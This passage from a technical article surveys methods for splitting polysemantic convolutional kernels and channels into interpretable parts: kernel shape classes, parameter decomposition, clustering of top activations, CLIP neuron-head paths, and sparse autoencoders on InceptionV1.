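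The researchers collected more than a million 7×7 kernels and as many 5×5 kernels from networks trained on ImageNet. For each size, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compressed each kernel to a single number between 0 and 1 and then reconstructed it from that number. They decoded 500 evenly spaced numbers to get a continuous series of typical kernels, which they divided into classes by eye.

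Most of the classes resemble a difference of Gaussians or one of its derivatives. A difference of Gaussians is a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one, giving a positive centre with a negative surround. Its first derivative is positive on one side and negative on the other, like the edge kernels above. Babaiee and colleagues name eight main classes: a positive centre, a negative centre, a cross-shaped version of each, and first derivatives in four directions. A more detailed count in the same paper gives ten. Babaiee and colleagues have no exact formula for the crosses, which look roughly like the sum of a horizontal and a vertical bump.

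A kernel counted as classified if its cosine similarity to some decoded kernel was above 0.7. This is a fairly loose match, allowing an angle of up to about 46°, but two random patterns of 49 numbers are rarely that close. About 95% of the kernels in the small ConvNeXt model were classified, as were 97% to 98% in the small ConvNeXtV2 models. The share was about 80% for two other networks and 57% for ConvMixer. One layer of the smallest HorNet model had almost no classifiable kernels, and Babaiee and colleagues could not find out why.

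These classes describe a kernel's shape rather than its meaning. If a channel responds to both dogs and cars, applying a depthwise kernel with a positive centre gives a result that responds to isolated dogs and isolated cars. The kernel cannot separate them because it has only one input channel. Only the pointwise kernels combine channels, and their 1×1 slices have no spatial shape to classify.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

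Babaiee and colleagues saw no such structure in the ordinary kernels of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, but the slices of these kernels do show some regularity in their symmetry. In the master's thesis *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, Frija-Altarac (2025) splits each slice into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. To form the symmetric part of a 3×3 slice, one replaces the four corner weights with their average, does the same for the four side weights, and keeps the centre. The antisymmetric part is the remainder.

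This method separates the blur-plus-edge kernel exactly into its two parts, which SVD combines. The corners are 0, 2, 0 and 2, which average 1. The sides are 2, 0, 4 and 2, which average 2, and the centre is 4. The symmetric part is therefore the blur, and the remainder is the vertical edge. The method fails on the sum of the two edges because the corners and the sides both average 0, so the whole kernel counts as antisymmetric. Each method finds parts that fit its own definition, and whether a person would want those parts depends on how the kernel was built.

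Frija-Altarac uses the split to describe how a convolution followed by a ReLU moves activity across an image. On this account, a symmetric kernel spreads activity evenly and leaves its centre of mass in place, while an antisymmetric one generally shifts it. Frija-Altarac presents the claim about symmetric kernels as a theorem, but it does not hold for every input. Suppose a symmetric kernel has 4 in the centre, −1 on each side and 0 in the corners, and the input is 3 at one position, 1 at the position to its right, and 0 elsewhere. After the ReLU, the output is 11 and 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. The centre of mass moves from 0.25 to about 0.08 positions to the right of the first position. The claim does hold if only one position is active or if no weight is negative.

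The thesis also measures how much of a slice a network needs. Any 3×3 slice is a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns, the basis of the discrete cosine transform used in image compression. The three simplest are a constant, a left-to-right gradient and a top-to-bottom gradient. When Frija-Altarac trained VGG16 and ResNet20 with only these three on a dataset of small photographs, the networks reached 91% and 92% of their usual accuracy. Retraining networks already trained on ImageNet gave about 93%. Early layers were mostly antisymmetric, and deeper ones were more symmetric.

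So an ordinary kernel is complex as a whole, even though its slices may be fairly simple. Keeping three patterns per slice reduces a 3×3×512 kernel from 4,608 numbers to 1,536, which must still encode the strength and sign of each of the 512 channels. A kernel can mix dogs and cars entirely through how it weights those channels. The slices for fur, snouts, wheels and windows could all have the same flat pattern, and then their shapes would not separate the two concepts. Even if every slice had one of ten shapes, 512 slices would allow 10⁵¹² combinations.

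### Parts that the network uses only sometimes

Unlike the methods above, parameter decomposition looks for parts of the weights that the network needs on some inputs but not on others. It therefore uses data to choose the parts, although the parts are made of weights.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025). Its components have to meet three criteria. They should add up to the network's weights, as few of them as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple, which mainly means that its weight tables should have low rank. (The rank of a table is the number of separable pieces it needs.)

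Kernels A and B show how these criteria can favour a split by meaning. Consider some possible ways to divide their weights:

| Components | Needed for a dog | Needed for a car | Rank of each component |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kernel A and kernel B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The two SVD pieces | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A dog part and a car part | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dog part contains (1, 2, 0, 0) in both kernels' rows. The car part contains (0, 0, 2, 1) in kernel A's row and zeros in kernel B's row. This is the only option in the table that needs a single rank-one component for each patch.

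The result depends on both the data and the rest of the layer. If every patch contained both a dog and a car, the network would need both concept parts each time, and splitting by concept would have no advantage over splitting by kernel. If kernel A were the only kernel, the criteria would not favour separating dogs from cars either, because the undivided kernel is already a single rank-one component. Splitting by concept has an advantage here because kernel B shares the dog weights with kernel A.

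In practice, there are too many options to list, so Braun and colleagues train the components by gradient descent. For each input, they use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the network's output. They keep the components with the largest estimates and train them to reproduce the output on their own. The training also penalises high rank and any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.

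Parameter decomposition has been tested on small artificial networks whose correct parts were known. One was the toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, with 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10. SVD can find at most 2 components in the first case and 10 in the second, because it never returns more than the rank of the weight matrix. Parameter decomposition recovered a component for every feature. The average cosine similarity with the true weights was above 0.99, although the components were about 7% to 11% too small. In another test, a network with 50 neurons approximated 100 functions, and the method found a component for each. Some components also contained part of a second function, more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

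The earlier method needed a lot of computation, because each component was as large as the network, and it worked only within a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced a version that needs less. It represents each weight table as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, whose number can exceed the table's rank. A small second network predicts how important each subcomponent is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and the subcomponents are adjusted so that the resulting output matches the original network's. A penalty keeps the predicted importances low.

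Removing subcomponents by random amounts helps to expose those that cancel each other. Suppose two subcomponents contribute 5 and −5 on some input. Removing both changes nothing, so they might appear unnecessary. But removing half of the first alone lowers the output by 2.5, which shows that some combinations of removals do change the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey report that this version recovered the known parts in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where its predecessor had failed.

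In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025), Christensen and Smith applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They recovered the expected mechanism in a two-layer toy transformer and decomposed GPT-2-small using two sentences about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Suppressing subcomponents that were active on the athletes' names made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated examples. With so little data, training can use idle subcomponents to build a computation that the original network never performed. They tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

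*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) replaced the random removals with adversarial ones, chosen to damage the output as much as possible, which is a much stricter test. Suppose there are 100 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, of which half contribute 0.1 each to the output and half contribute −0.1. Removing a random fraction of each typically changes the output by about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel. An adversary can remove only the positive ones, which changes the output by 5.

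The adversarial version decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, still small by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues report that its subcomponents are about as interpretable as the features found by methods that approximate each layer with a simpler function. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which is evidence that the subcomponents have specific functions.

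These experiments cover only transformers and toy networks with fully connected layers, so they do not establish how well the approach works on convolutional kernels. Bushnaq and colleagues say that it applies readily to any architecture, and one way to apply it to a convolutional layer might be to decompose the table that Praggastis and colleagues use. Each rank-one subcomponent would be a kernel-shaped pattern with a strength for every output channel. A polysemantic kernel's row in each subcomponent would be one part of that kernel, and the parts would add up to the kernel, apart from any training error.

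A convolution uses the same weights at every position, which complicates the method. A photograph with a dog in one corner and a car in another would need both the dog part and the car part, even though no single position needs both. The method would therefore have to estimate each part's importance separately at each position, much as Christensen and Smith do for each word in a sentence.

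## Sorting a channel's responses by concept: apples and sports, lipstick and boars

Unlike the methods in the previous section, which start from the weights, the virtual splits described in the first section start from the images. If a channel responds to dogs and cars, its strongest responses should fall into two groups that a clustering algorithm may be able to find.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used clustering to get better pictures of what units respond to. For a channel in a variant of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they collected the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000 images, that activated it most. They described each one by the values of all the layer's channels at the relevant position, compressed these descriptions to two dimensions, and clustered them with k-means, which places k centres among the points, then repeatedly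 assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points. For each cluster, they started feature visualisation from the average of the 15 images nearest the centre instead of from random noise, which gave each cluster its own picture.

For the output unit "grocery store", the pictures included rows of produce and the front of a shop, which are facets of one concept. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the number of clusters (ten for the output units), so the number of pictures is not evidence of how many meanings a unit has.

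### Apples, sports and nets

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, looked for clusters that correspond to different concepts. They studied Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, and mainly its layer Mixed 7b, which has 2,048 channels and lies near the end of the network. They used 130 ImageNet photographs from each class. They call each channel a neuron and apply the following procedure to it.

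1. Run every image through the network and average each channel over all positions. Each image becomes a list of 2,048 numbers, its pooled activations.
2. Take the 100 images with the highest average for the neuron under study.
3. Calculate the straight-line distance between the pooled activations of every pair of these images.
4. Apply agglomerative clustering, which starts with each image as its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters. Stop when the closest pair is further apart than a threshold (here 15), and count the clusters.
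5. Run k-means with that number of clusters. Remove outliers, and discard any cluster with fewer than five images.
6. Average the pooled activations in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1. This is the concept vector.

Neuron 35 responded strongly to apples, to sports scenes and, in three images, to net-like patterns. The procedure found these three clusters, discarded the net cluster because it was too small, and produced one concept vector for apples and one for sports. Only 52 of the 100 images remained, so the two vectors describe about half of the neuron's strongest responses.

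Other neurons in the layer responded to both peacocks and vans, or to both toilet paper rolls and the faces of one dog breed. Neuron 16 had a single cluster, of elliptical shapes. O'Mahony and colleagues found that most of the neurons they analysed were polysemantic to some degree.

The images with the largest projections on the apple concept vector showed apples, and those for the sports vector showed sports. Feature visualisation of neuron 35 gave no recognisable picture. For the apple vector, it gave round shapes with a dent like the one around an apple's stem, and for the sports vector, it gave large green squares resembling pitches. These pictures are useful evidence because the optimiser produced them without using the clustered photographs.

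Another comparison in the paper is less informative. The images in a cluster have much larger projections on their concept vector than on the neuron's own axis. But the average projection of a cluster on a direction v of length 1 is v · m, where m is the cluster's mean. This is largest when v points along m, which the concept vector does by definition.

A concept vector is also a direction across all 2,048 channels, not a part of the neuron. The apple vector includes whatever else tends to appear in photographs of apples, such as leaves or bowls. It does not show which weights in neuron 35's kernel respond to apples, and the two concept vectors do not add up to the neuron.

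### What eight people could confirm

To test whether the concepts make sense to people, O'Mahony and colleagues gave a ten-question form to eight participants, three of them domain experts. They used concepts from the first eight neurons of the layer and picked the images at random from those with the largest projections, so they could not choose only the best examples.

In four questions, participants looked for an intruder among images of one concept. The intruder came from another concept vector found from the same neuron or starting point. All 32 answers were correct. In another four questions, participants judged whether a given label fitted a set of images, and they agreed with the label in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The exception was an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". In the remaining two questions, participants came up with their own labels.

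People could tell the clusters apart, but the test was easy. A peacock would stand out among vans, for example, even if the vans were mixed with buses and lorries. Agreeing with a suggested label is also easier than coming up with the same one independently. And because all the images came from the top of each concept vector's list, the test did not cover weaker responses. Neuron 35 was not one of the eight neurons tested, so the results are not direct evidence about its apple and sports vectors.

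### Where to stop merging

The number of concepts depends on the threshold. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, some of which show scuba divers. The table gives the number of clusters that O'Mahony and colleagues read from their diagrams for this neuron and for neuron 35. The last row for neuron 35 follows from the others, because raising the threshold can only merge clusters.

| Threshold | Neuron 35 | Neuron 1 |
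|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 (apples, sports, nets) | 2 (underwater scenes, scuba divers) |
| About 16 to 17 | 2 (apples, sports) | 2 |
| About 18 to 28 | 2 | 1 (underwater) |
| Above about 28 | 1 | 1 |

O'Mahony and colleagues present the threshold as a way for the user to choose finer or coarser concepts. That is reasonable for exploring a neuron, but you can't tell from the number of concepts alone whether a neuron is polysemantic. At a threshold of 15, neuron 1 has two concepts, divers and coral, although they are plainly related. The range of thresholds over which two concepts stay separate may be more informative. That range is about 12 units for apples and sports, but only about 3 for divers and other underwater scenes.

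Whether two groups stay separate depends on their sizes as well as on how much their content differs. O'Mahony and colleagues use Ward's method, which merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. In common software, the merging distance of two clusters with m and n images is √(2mn/(m + n)) times the distance between their centres. With a threshold of 15, two groups of 50 images stay separate if their centres are more than about 2.1 apart, while a group of 3 and a group of 97 need centres more than about 6.2 apart. The method is therefore more likely to merge a rare meaning into a common one. Even if the rare meaning is different enough to stay separate, as the nets were, the rule about five images removes it.

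### Lipstick and boars

Pooled activations reflect everything in a photograph, including things that don't affect the neuron under study. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) therefore clustered the contributions that a neuron receives from the layer below. They assumed that each meaning of a neuron has its own circuit, so images of lipstick and images of boars would activate it through different channels.

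"Splitting Polysemantic Convolutional Kernels into Interpretable Parts" studies the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, three image classifiers named after their number of layers. For each unit k, it takes the 100 images with the highest activation at any single position. O'Mahony and colleagues used the average over all positions instead, which favours different images. For example, on a grid of 8 × 8 positions, an image with an activation of 20 at one position and 0 elsewhere averages only about 0.3, so an image with an activation of 1 everywhere would rank above it by average and below it by maximum.

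For each image, Dreyer and colleagues calculated a score for every channel i of the layer below:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the activation of the lower channel, and the derivative is how much the unit's activation changes per small change in Aᵢ. If a kernel is followed by a ReLU and its output is positive, the derivative is the weight, so Rᵢ is the weight times Aᵢ. The list of scores is then the contribution vector from the first section. The formula is a simple case of layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that can pass such scores further down the network. Dreyer and colleagues stopped after one layer and left clustering on whole circuits to future work.

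They then divided the 100 vectors into two clusters with k-means. Each cluster centre represents a "virtual neuron". To classify a new image, one calculates its vector and finds the nearest centre.

For the dog-and-car kernel from the first section, the centres might be (2, 2, 0, 0, 1) for dogs and (0, 0, 2, 2, 1) for cars. A new patch with values of 1 for fur, snout and contrast has the contributions (1, 2, 0, 0, 1). Its distance is 1 from the dog centre and about 3.6 from the car centre, so it counts as a dog.

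The rule assigns every image to exactly one centre, which causes problems for images that contain both concepts or neither. The dog at a car window has the contributions (2, 2, 2, 2, 1) and is equally far from both centres. A patch with a contrast value of 5 and a fur value of only 0.1 excites the kernel about as much as a real dog does. It is far from both centres, but the rule classifies it as a dog because of the trace of fur.

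In ResNet-50, units #1929 and #1506 are among the clear cases of polysemanticity. Dreyer and colleagues split one into lipstick and boars, and the other into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings, though the spots are arguably one concept in two settings. Another unit responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. Units #1498 and #712 each seemed to respond to a single concept, lines and coral respectively.

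Dreyer and colleagues also picked five units at random to see what an ordinary unit looks like. They judged two monosemantic and three polysemantic. Two of the polysemantic units split cleanly, but the third, #141, seemed to have three meanings, which two clusters could not separate.

### Activations or contributions

Dreyer and colleagues compared their method with clustering by activations, the approach of O'Mahony and colleagues. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to turn the crop into a vector. They then calculated two average distances: between vectors in the same cluster, which should be small if the split is good, and between vectors in different clusters, which should be large.

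Clustering by contributions separated the groups better than clustering by activations in all three ResNets, for every number of clusters from two to five. It came close to the separation from clustering the crops themselves with DINOv2, another image model, which Dreyer and colleagues treat as an ideal visual separation. Pairs of crops that CLIP placed close together also tended to have contribution vectors that were close together, and this relationship was weaker for activations.

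Unit #1028, for example, responds to vegetation on the horizon, and its top images also contain things like airplanes and boats. (The example probably comes from ResNet-101, since the appendix labels #1028 of ResNet-50 "human arms".) Suppose a layer has just three channels, for vegetation on the horizon, airplanes and boats. A photograph with vegetation and an airplane has the activations (3, 4, 0), and one with vegetation and a boat has (3, 0, 4). The distance between them is about 5.7. If the unit also responds to something unrelated, and a photograph of that has the activations (3, 0, 0), its distance from each of the other two is only 4. Clustering by activations could therefore separate the two horizons and group one of them with the unrelated photograph. In the contribution vectors, the airplane and the boat count only to the extent that they affect the unit.

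The comparison changes two things at once, however. Contribution vectors take account of the unit's weights, and they mainly describe the part of the image where the unit responded, whereas the activations that Dreyer and colleagues clustered describe the full image. Some of the improvement may come from focusing on that part of the image. Clustering the activations at the position of the strongest response, as Nguyen and colleagues did for convolutional layers, would have helped to separate the two effects.

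A more recent comparison, in *DUNE*, gave mixed results. It used a layer of DINOv2, a transformer, and compared parts built from contribution vectors with parts built from clusters of raw activations. The activation clusters scored higher on how similar the top images were in the network's own representation, as expected, since their directions came from that representation. Contribution vectors did better when other AI models judged which groups of images were more coherent, and much better on how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across many images. But the two methods also calculated activations differently, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of choosing what to cluster either.

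Clustering by activations and clustering by contributions can both fail when one class supplies many of the top images. Unit #614 of ResNet-50 responds to many photographs of lacewings, an insect. These are so similar that they form one cluster, and all the other images end up in the second cluster regardless of their content. Both methods failed in the same way on unit #1055, with photographs of buckeyes.

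In other cases, CLIP may be wrong. Unit #271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that correctly kept them together would get a worse score. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether a split should follow visual differences or the differences that matter to the network. For a kernel, it seems better to follow the differences that matter to the network, but CLIP can only measure those indirectly.

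### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means returns the requested number of clusters even if the data has none. Suppose that a unit's images are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With two clusters, k-means cuts the line in the middle. Images in the same cluster are then about 0.17 apart on average, and images in different clusters are 0.5 apart. This looks like a clear separation, although the images vary continuously. The effect is smaller for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, but some of it remains. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) addresses this problem by calibrating its score against a null baseline.

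Dreyer and colleagues dealt with it by comparing units. For most of the 2,048 units, splitting the top images into two clusters made the images within each cluster more similar, as measured by CLIP. The improvement was much larger for a few hundred units, which are probably the polysemantic ones. This method does not work well for units with three meanings. The top images of unit #1177 were very varied, but splitting them into two clusters hardly made each cluster more uniform, so this measure understates how polysemantic the unit is.

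Dreyer and colleagues also raised the number of clusters from two to five. The images within each cluster became more alike, while the distance between clusters often fell. They take this as a sign that most units are rather monosemantic. That conclusion may be too strong, because if a unit has exactly two meanings, a third cluster has to split one of them, which also lowers the average distance between clusters. The result is therefore evidence against three or more well-separated meanings in most units, but it does not distinguish one meaning from two.

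*DUNE* uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, leaves out isolated points, and determines the number of groups from the data. If it finds only one group, the unit stays whole. Published examples range from one part to eight. With the rest of the method unchanged, HDBSCAN gave more coherent parts than k-means, but k-means was slightly better at producing parts whose activation can be predicted from a single concept.

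The number of parts still depends on settings such as the minimum group size. Units had about eight parts on average in the main experiments and about four in a separate series of tests with different settings. Coherence scores changed little as the settings varied, which suggests that the groups are reasonable at several levels of detail but doesn't show that any one level is correct.

Estimates of how many units are polysemantic vary. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they looked at. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of 2,048 units benefited greatly from a split. HDBSCAN divided 673 of the 768 units in the DINOv2 layer, using the settings that gave about four parts per unit. Some of this variation may be real because the networks differ, but the criteria also differ. For example, splitting a unit into "general underwater scenes" and "scuba divers" is a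 success by one criterion but unnecessary by another.

### Responses below the top hundred

A sample with 130 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 130,000 images, so the top 100 are less than 0.1% of it. A virtual split based on those 100 doesn't show how the channel responds to the rest. For example, the three images of nets in neuron 35's top 100 could be an accident, or they could be the strongest examples of a third meaning that becomes common further down the list. If nets also made up 3% of the top 1,000, there would be about 30 of them, enough to form their own cluster.

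A longer list is easy to make. Nguyen and colleagues used the top 2% of their images and saw no improvement in their pictures with shorter lists of 0.05% to 0.3%. *DUNE* took two random positions from each ImageNet training image in its main experiments, about 2.6 million in total. Its published examples are based on the strongest 400,000 for each unit, or roughly 15%.

The weaker responses in a longer list are harder to interpret. A response of 5 that comes from two large contributions is fairly easy to explain. When a response of 1 comes from twenty small contributions, another image can produce the same value through a slightly different combination, and the vectors may not form groups at all. A clustering algorithm that leaves isolated points unassigned can handle this, but k-means assigns every image to a cluster, so the unclear ones shift the centres.

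### Following a channel to the heads that read it

These methods all group images by what goes into a channel or what surrounds it. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, instead split a channel by where its output goes. This requires no clustering and applies to every response, however weak.

They studied versions of CLIP that process images with a ResNet. Its last convolutional layer leads to an attention layer with several heads, 48 in the network they mainly used. Each head takes a weighted average of every channel over the positions in the image, with more weight on the positions it attends to. It then multiplies each average by a fixed list of weights for that channel. The contribution of channel n through head h is

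r(n, h) = s(n, h) · W(n, h), where s(n, h) = Σ aᵢ(h) · zᵢ(n)

Here zᵢ(n) is the channel's value at position i, aᵢ(h) is the head's attention to that position, and W(n, h) is the fixed list of weights. One extra position holds the average over the image. The contributions of all channels through all heads add up to CLIP's vector for the image, so the split loses nothing.

Suppose a channel has the value 4 on the left of an image and 0 on the right. If head 1 puts ¾ of its attention on the left and head 2 puts ¼ there, the channel contributes 3W₁ + W₂. In another image where the channel has the same values but the two heads' attention is swapped, it contributes W₁ + 3W₂. So the same channel activity can push CLIP's output in different directions, depending on where the heads attend.

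When Bu and Gandelsman replaced each contribution with its closest approximation along one direction per neuron–head pair, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. It fell to 66.9% with one direction per neuron and to 70.0% with four. The result for pairs follows from the formula, because r(n, h) is always a number times the same list W(n, h), though they present it as an empirical finding. The lower accuracy with one direction per neuron shows that the heads often use the same neuron in noticeably different ways.

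The pairs also differ a lot in importance. Keeping the most important 20% and replacing the rest with their average values reduced accuracy by only about 5%.

The contributions are in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, so one can compare them directly with words. Neuron #624 is closest to words like "wings", "butterfly" and "kite", and its top images show butterflies. Its path through head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it, but the words found for this path include "butterfly" and nothing about clothing. Bu and Gandelsman therefore searched for such cases by comparing top images. ChatGPT proposed candidates, which they then inspected. They found several in each of six neurons drawn at random from thirty whose directions were close to some English word.

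This search was for narrower versions of a neuron's concept. Pictures of butterfly clothing are a subset of butterfly pictures, so finding them does not separate two unrelated meanings. There is no particular reason to expect the heads to separate unrelated meanings. If a neuron responds to butterflies and routers, and all 48 heads read it in both cases, all 48 parts may still respond to both. Bu and Gandelsman report that neuron-head pairs remain polysemantic. They add that far more pairs than neurons have closely similar top images, but there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so one would expect a higher count even if the share were the same.

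"Splitting Polysemantic Convolutional Kernels into Interpretable Parts" also uses the pairs to mark objects in images. For each class, it combines the activity of the pairs closest to the class name into a map. With 20,000 pairs per class, the overlap with the correct regions was 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method tested on the same network. With only the closest 100 pairs, it was 20.0%. One would expect a hundred clean detectors of a class to do better, so this result also suggests that the best-matching pairs are not clean detectors.

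### Working with a part that is not a channel

In its comparison table, *DUNE* lists the methods of O'Mahony and colleagues and of Dreyer and colleagues as lossless but not explicit, and it adds in the text that feature visualisation can't be applied directly to the parts they produce. This is too strict for concept vectors, since O'Mahony and colleagues did visualise the apple and sports directions. But these are directions of the whole layer, and an image that follows one closely may not activate neuron 35 very much.

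A virtual neuron from contribution clustering is harder to visualise because it has no activation to maximise, only a centre that an image can be near. Starting the optimisation from the average of the images in one cluster, a technique from Nguyen and colleagues, would not solve this. The optimisation would still maximise the original channel, so it could add a boar to an image that started as lipstick.

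Editing raises the same difficulty, because setting the channel to zero removes both the lipstick and the boars. Subtracting a concept vector from the layer's activations changes many channels at once, including those that other concepts depend on. One could zero the channel only when an image is nearest to the boar centre, but this adds a rule from outside the network, and it would also remove the lipstick from an image with both concepts. Neuron–head pairs are easier to edit because each has its own weights W(n, h), which can be changed or deleted separately. That works only in the last layer, where an attention layer provides the separate paths. An ordinary kernel has no such paths, so Hesse and colleagues create them by dividing the kernel's weights among new channels.

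## Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

The clustering methods in the previous section group the strongest responses of one channel at a time. A feature spread thinly over many channels may not appear among the strongest responses of any of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find such a feature because it describes all the channels of a layer together. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 the following year.

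### One vector per position

To train an SAE on a convolutional layer, one reads off the values of all its channels at one position and treats them as a vector x. For a 224×224 image, layer mixed3b has a grid of 28×28 positions and therefore gives 784 vectors. The SAE handles each one separately, with no information about where in the image it came from, and approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

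Each dᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i at that position, and b is a constant vector. The SAE's encoder computes fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ), where eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is a constant. Its decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as there are channels, and this ratio is called the expansion factor.

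Training minimises a loss with two terms. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give the general form, which with the common L1 penalty is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term measures the reconstruction error as the squared distance between x and the rebuilt vector x̂. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of this penalty. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could rebuild the same vector in many different ways.

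Suppose that a feature adds 3 to one channel and 4 to another. If the SAE has one dictionary direction for each channel, it needs strengths of 3 and 4, and the penalty is 7λ. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), it needs a single strength of 5, and the penalty is 5λ. Training therefore favours directions that span several channels, provided the pattern occurs often enough for the dictionary to include a direction for it. The penalty also makes the reconstruction too small. With the single direction, the loss is lowest at a strength of 5 − λ/2, which is 4.5 when λ = 1.

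### Missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the five earliest layers that the Circuits thread studied. Each of the last two layers joins the outputs of parallel branches with different kernel sizes, and Gorton used only one branch from each layer. The channel counts in the table come from InceptionV1's architecture.

| Layer | Channels used | Expansion factor | Features |
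|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

Gorton sampled 10 positions from each ImageNet training image and trained each SAE on a total of 5 billion activation vectors. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so each vector appeared several hundred times during training. Most positions show background and produce small activations. To use less computation on them, Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations, which also makes the SAE less likely to learn features that are always weak.

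The curve detectors in mixed3b were a good test because researchers already understood them well from their weights. Gorton measured how the SAE features responded to synthetic curves of many orientations and radii, as the Circuits researchers had done with the channels. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations between those of the known detectors, for which no channel existed.

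These results show that the layer carries information about the missing orientations, but not that the network represents each one as a separate feature. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, with each feature covering a shorter arc. Orientation also varies continuously, so an SAE with 768 features may fill a gap only because it has spare features.

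### A channel for two curves

Gorton also looked at channels that respond to several things. The SAE broke down channel 44 of conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise, into features for brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns. Channel 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, appeared to split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

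Gorton examined channel 359 of mixed3b in the most detail. This channel is a "double curve" detector that responds to curves in two very different orientations. An SAE divides a channel's activation among features, and each feature's share is its strength multiplied by the channel's entry in that feature's direction. For example, if the left-curve direction has the entry 0.6 for channel 359 and the feature's strength is 10, the feature accounts for 6 of the channel's activation. The three features with the largest entries for channel 359 were a left curve, a right curve and another double curve.

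The third feature looked like a failure to separate the other two. To check, Gorton trained two more SAEs with a higher λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the left-curve and right-curve features grew. This makes it more likely that the double curve is a by-product of the training settings. But λ has no correct value, and a large enough λ would also suppress real features.

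Curves in two orientations are also more alike than dogs and cars, since both are curves. Gorton describes the study as a very early report and does not systematically test how typical its examples are. The study does avoid the common mistake of judging a feature only by its strongest activations. Its example images come from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum, so a feature that is clear only at the top of its range would stand out.

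### Later layers and their branches

Unrelated meanings such as cats and cars appear later in the network. Gorton published a preliminary study of mixed5b, the last of the mixed layers, as a blog post in 2024. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025), the post reported interpretable features within that layer's polysemantic channels and a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b.

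Bozoukov studied the five layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e, with a different kind of SAE. In an ordinary SAE, many features can be "dead", meaning they almost never activate. Bozoukov cites a language-model SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps the k strongest features for each vector and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) proposed it as a way to control sparsity directly. This kind of SAE needs no L1 penalty, so its loss is the reconstruction error alone, and it avoids the shrinking described above. But it allows the same number of features for every vector, whether it comes from a blank wall or a crowded street.

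Bozoukov set k to 32 and the expansion factor to 16, and used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder to reduce the number of dead features. Each SAE was trained on about a billion vectors from the 10 positions in each image where activations were largest. Each one covered all branches of its layer, because a feature can be spread over several branches.

The branches appeared to specialise in different kinds of features. The 5×5 branch contributed to features for complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b, and particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features in mixed4d drew largely on the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced one circuit from features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b, through a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, to features for white fluffy fur and dog legs in mixed4d.

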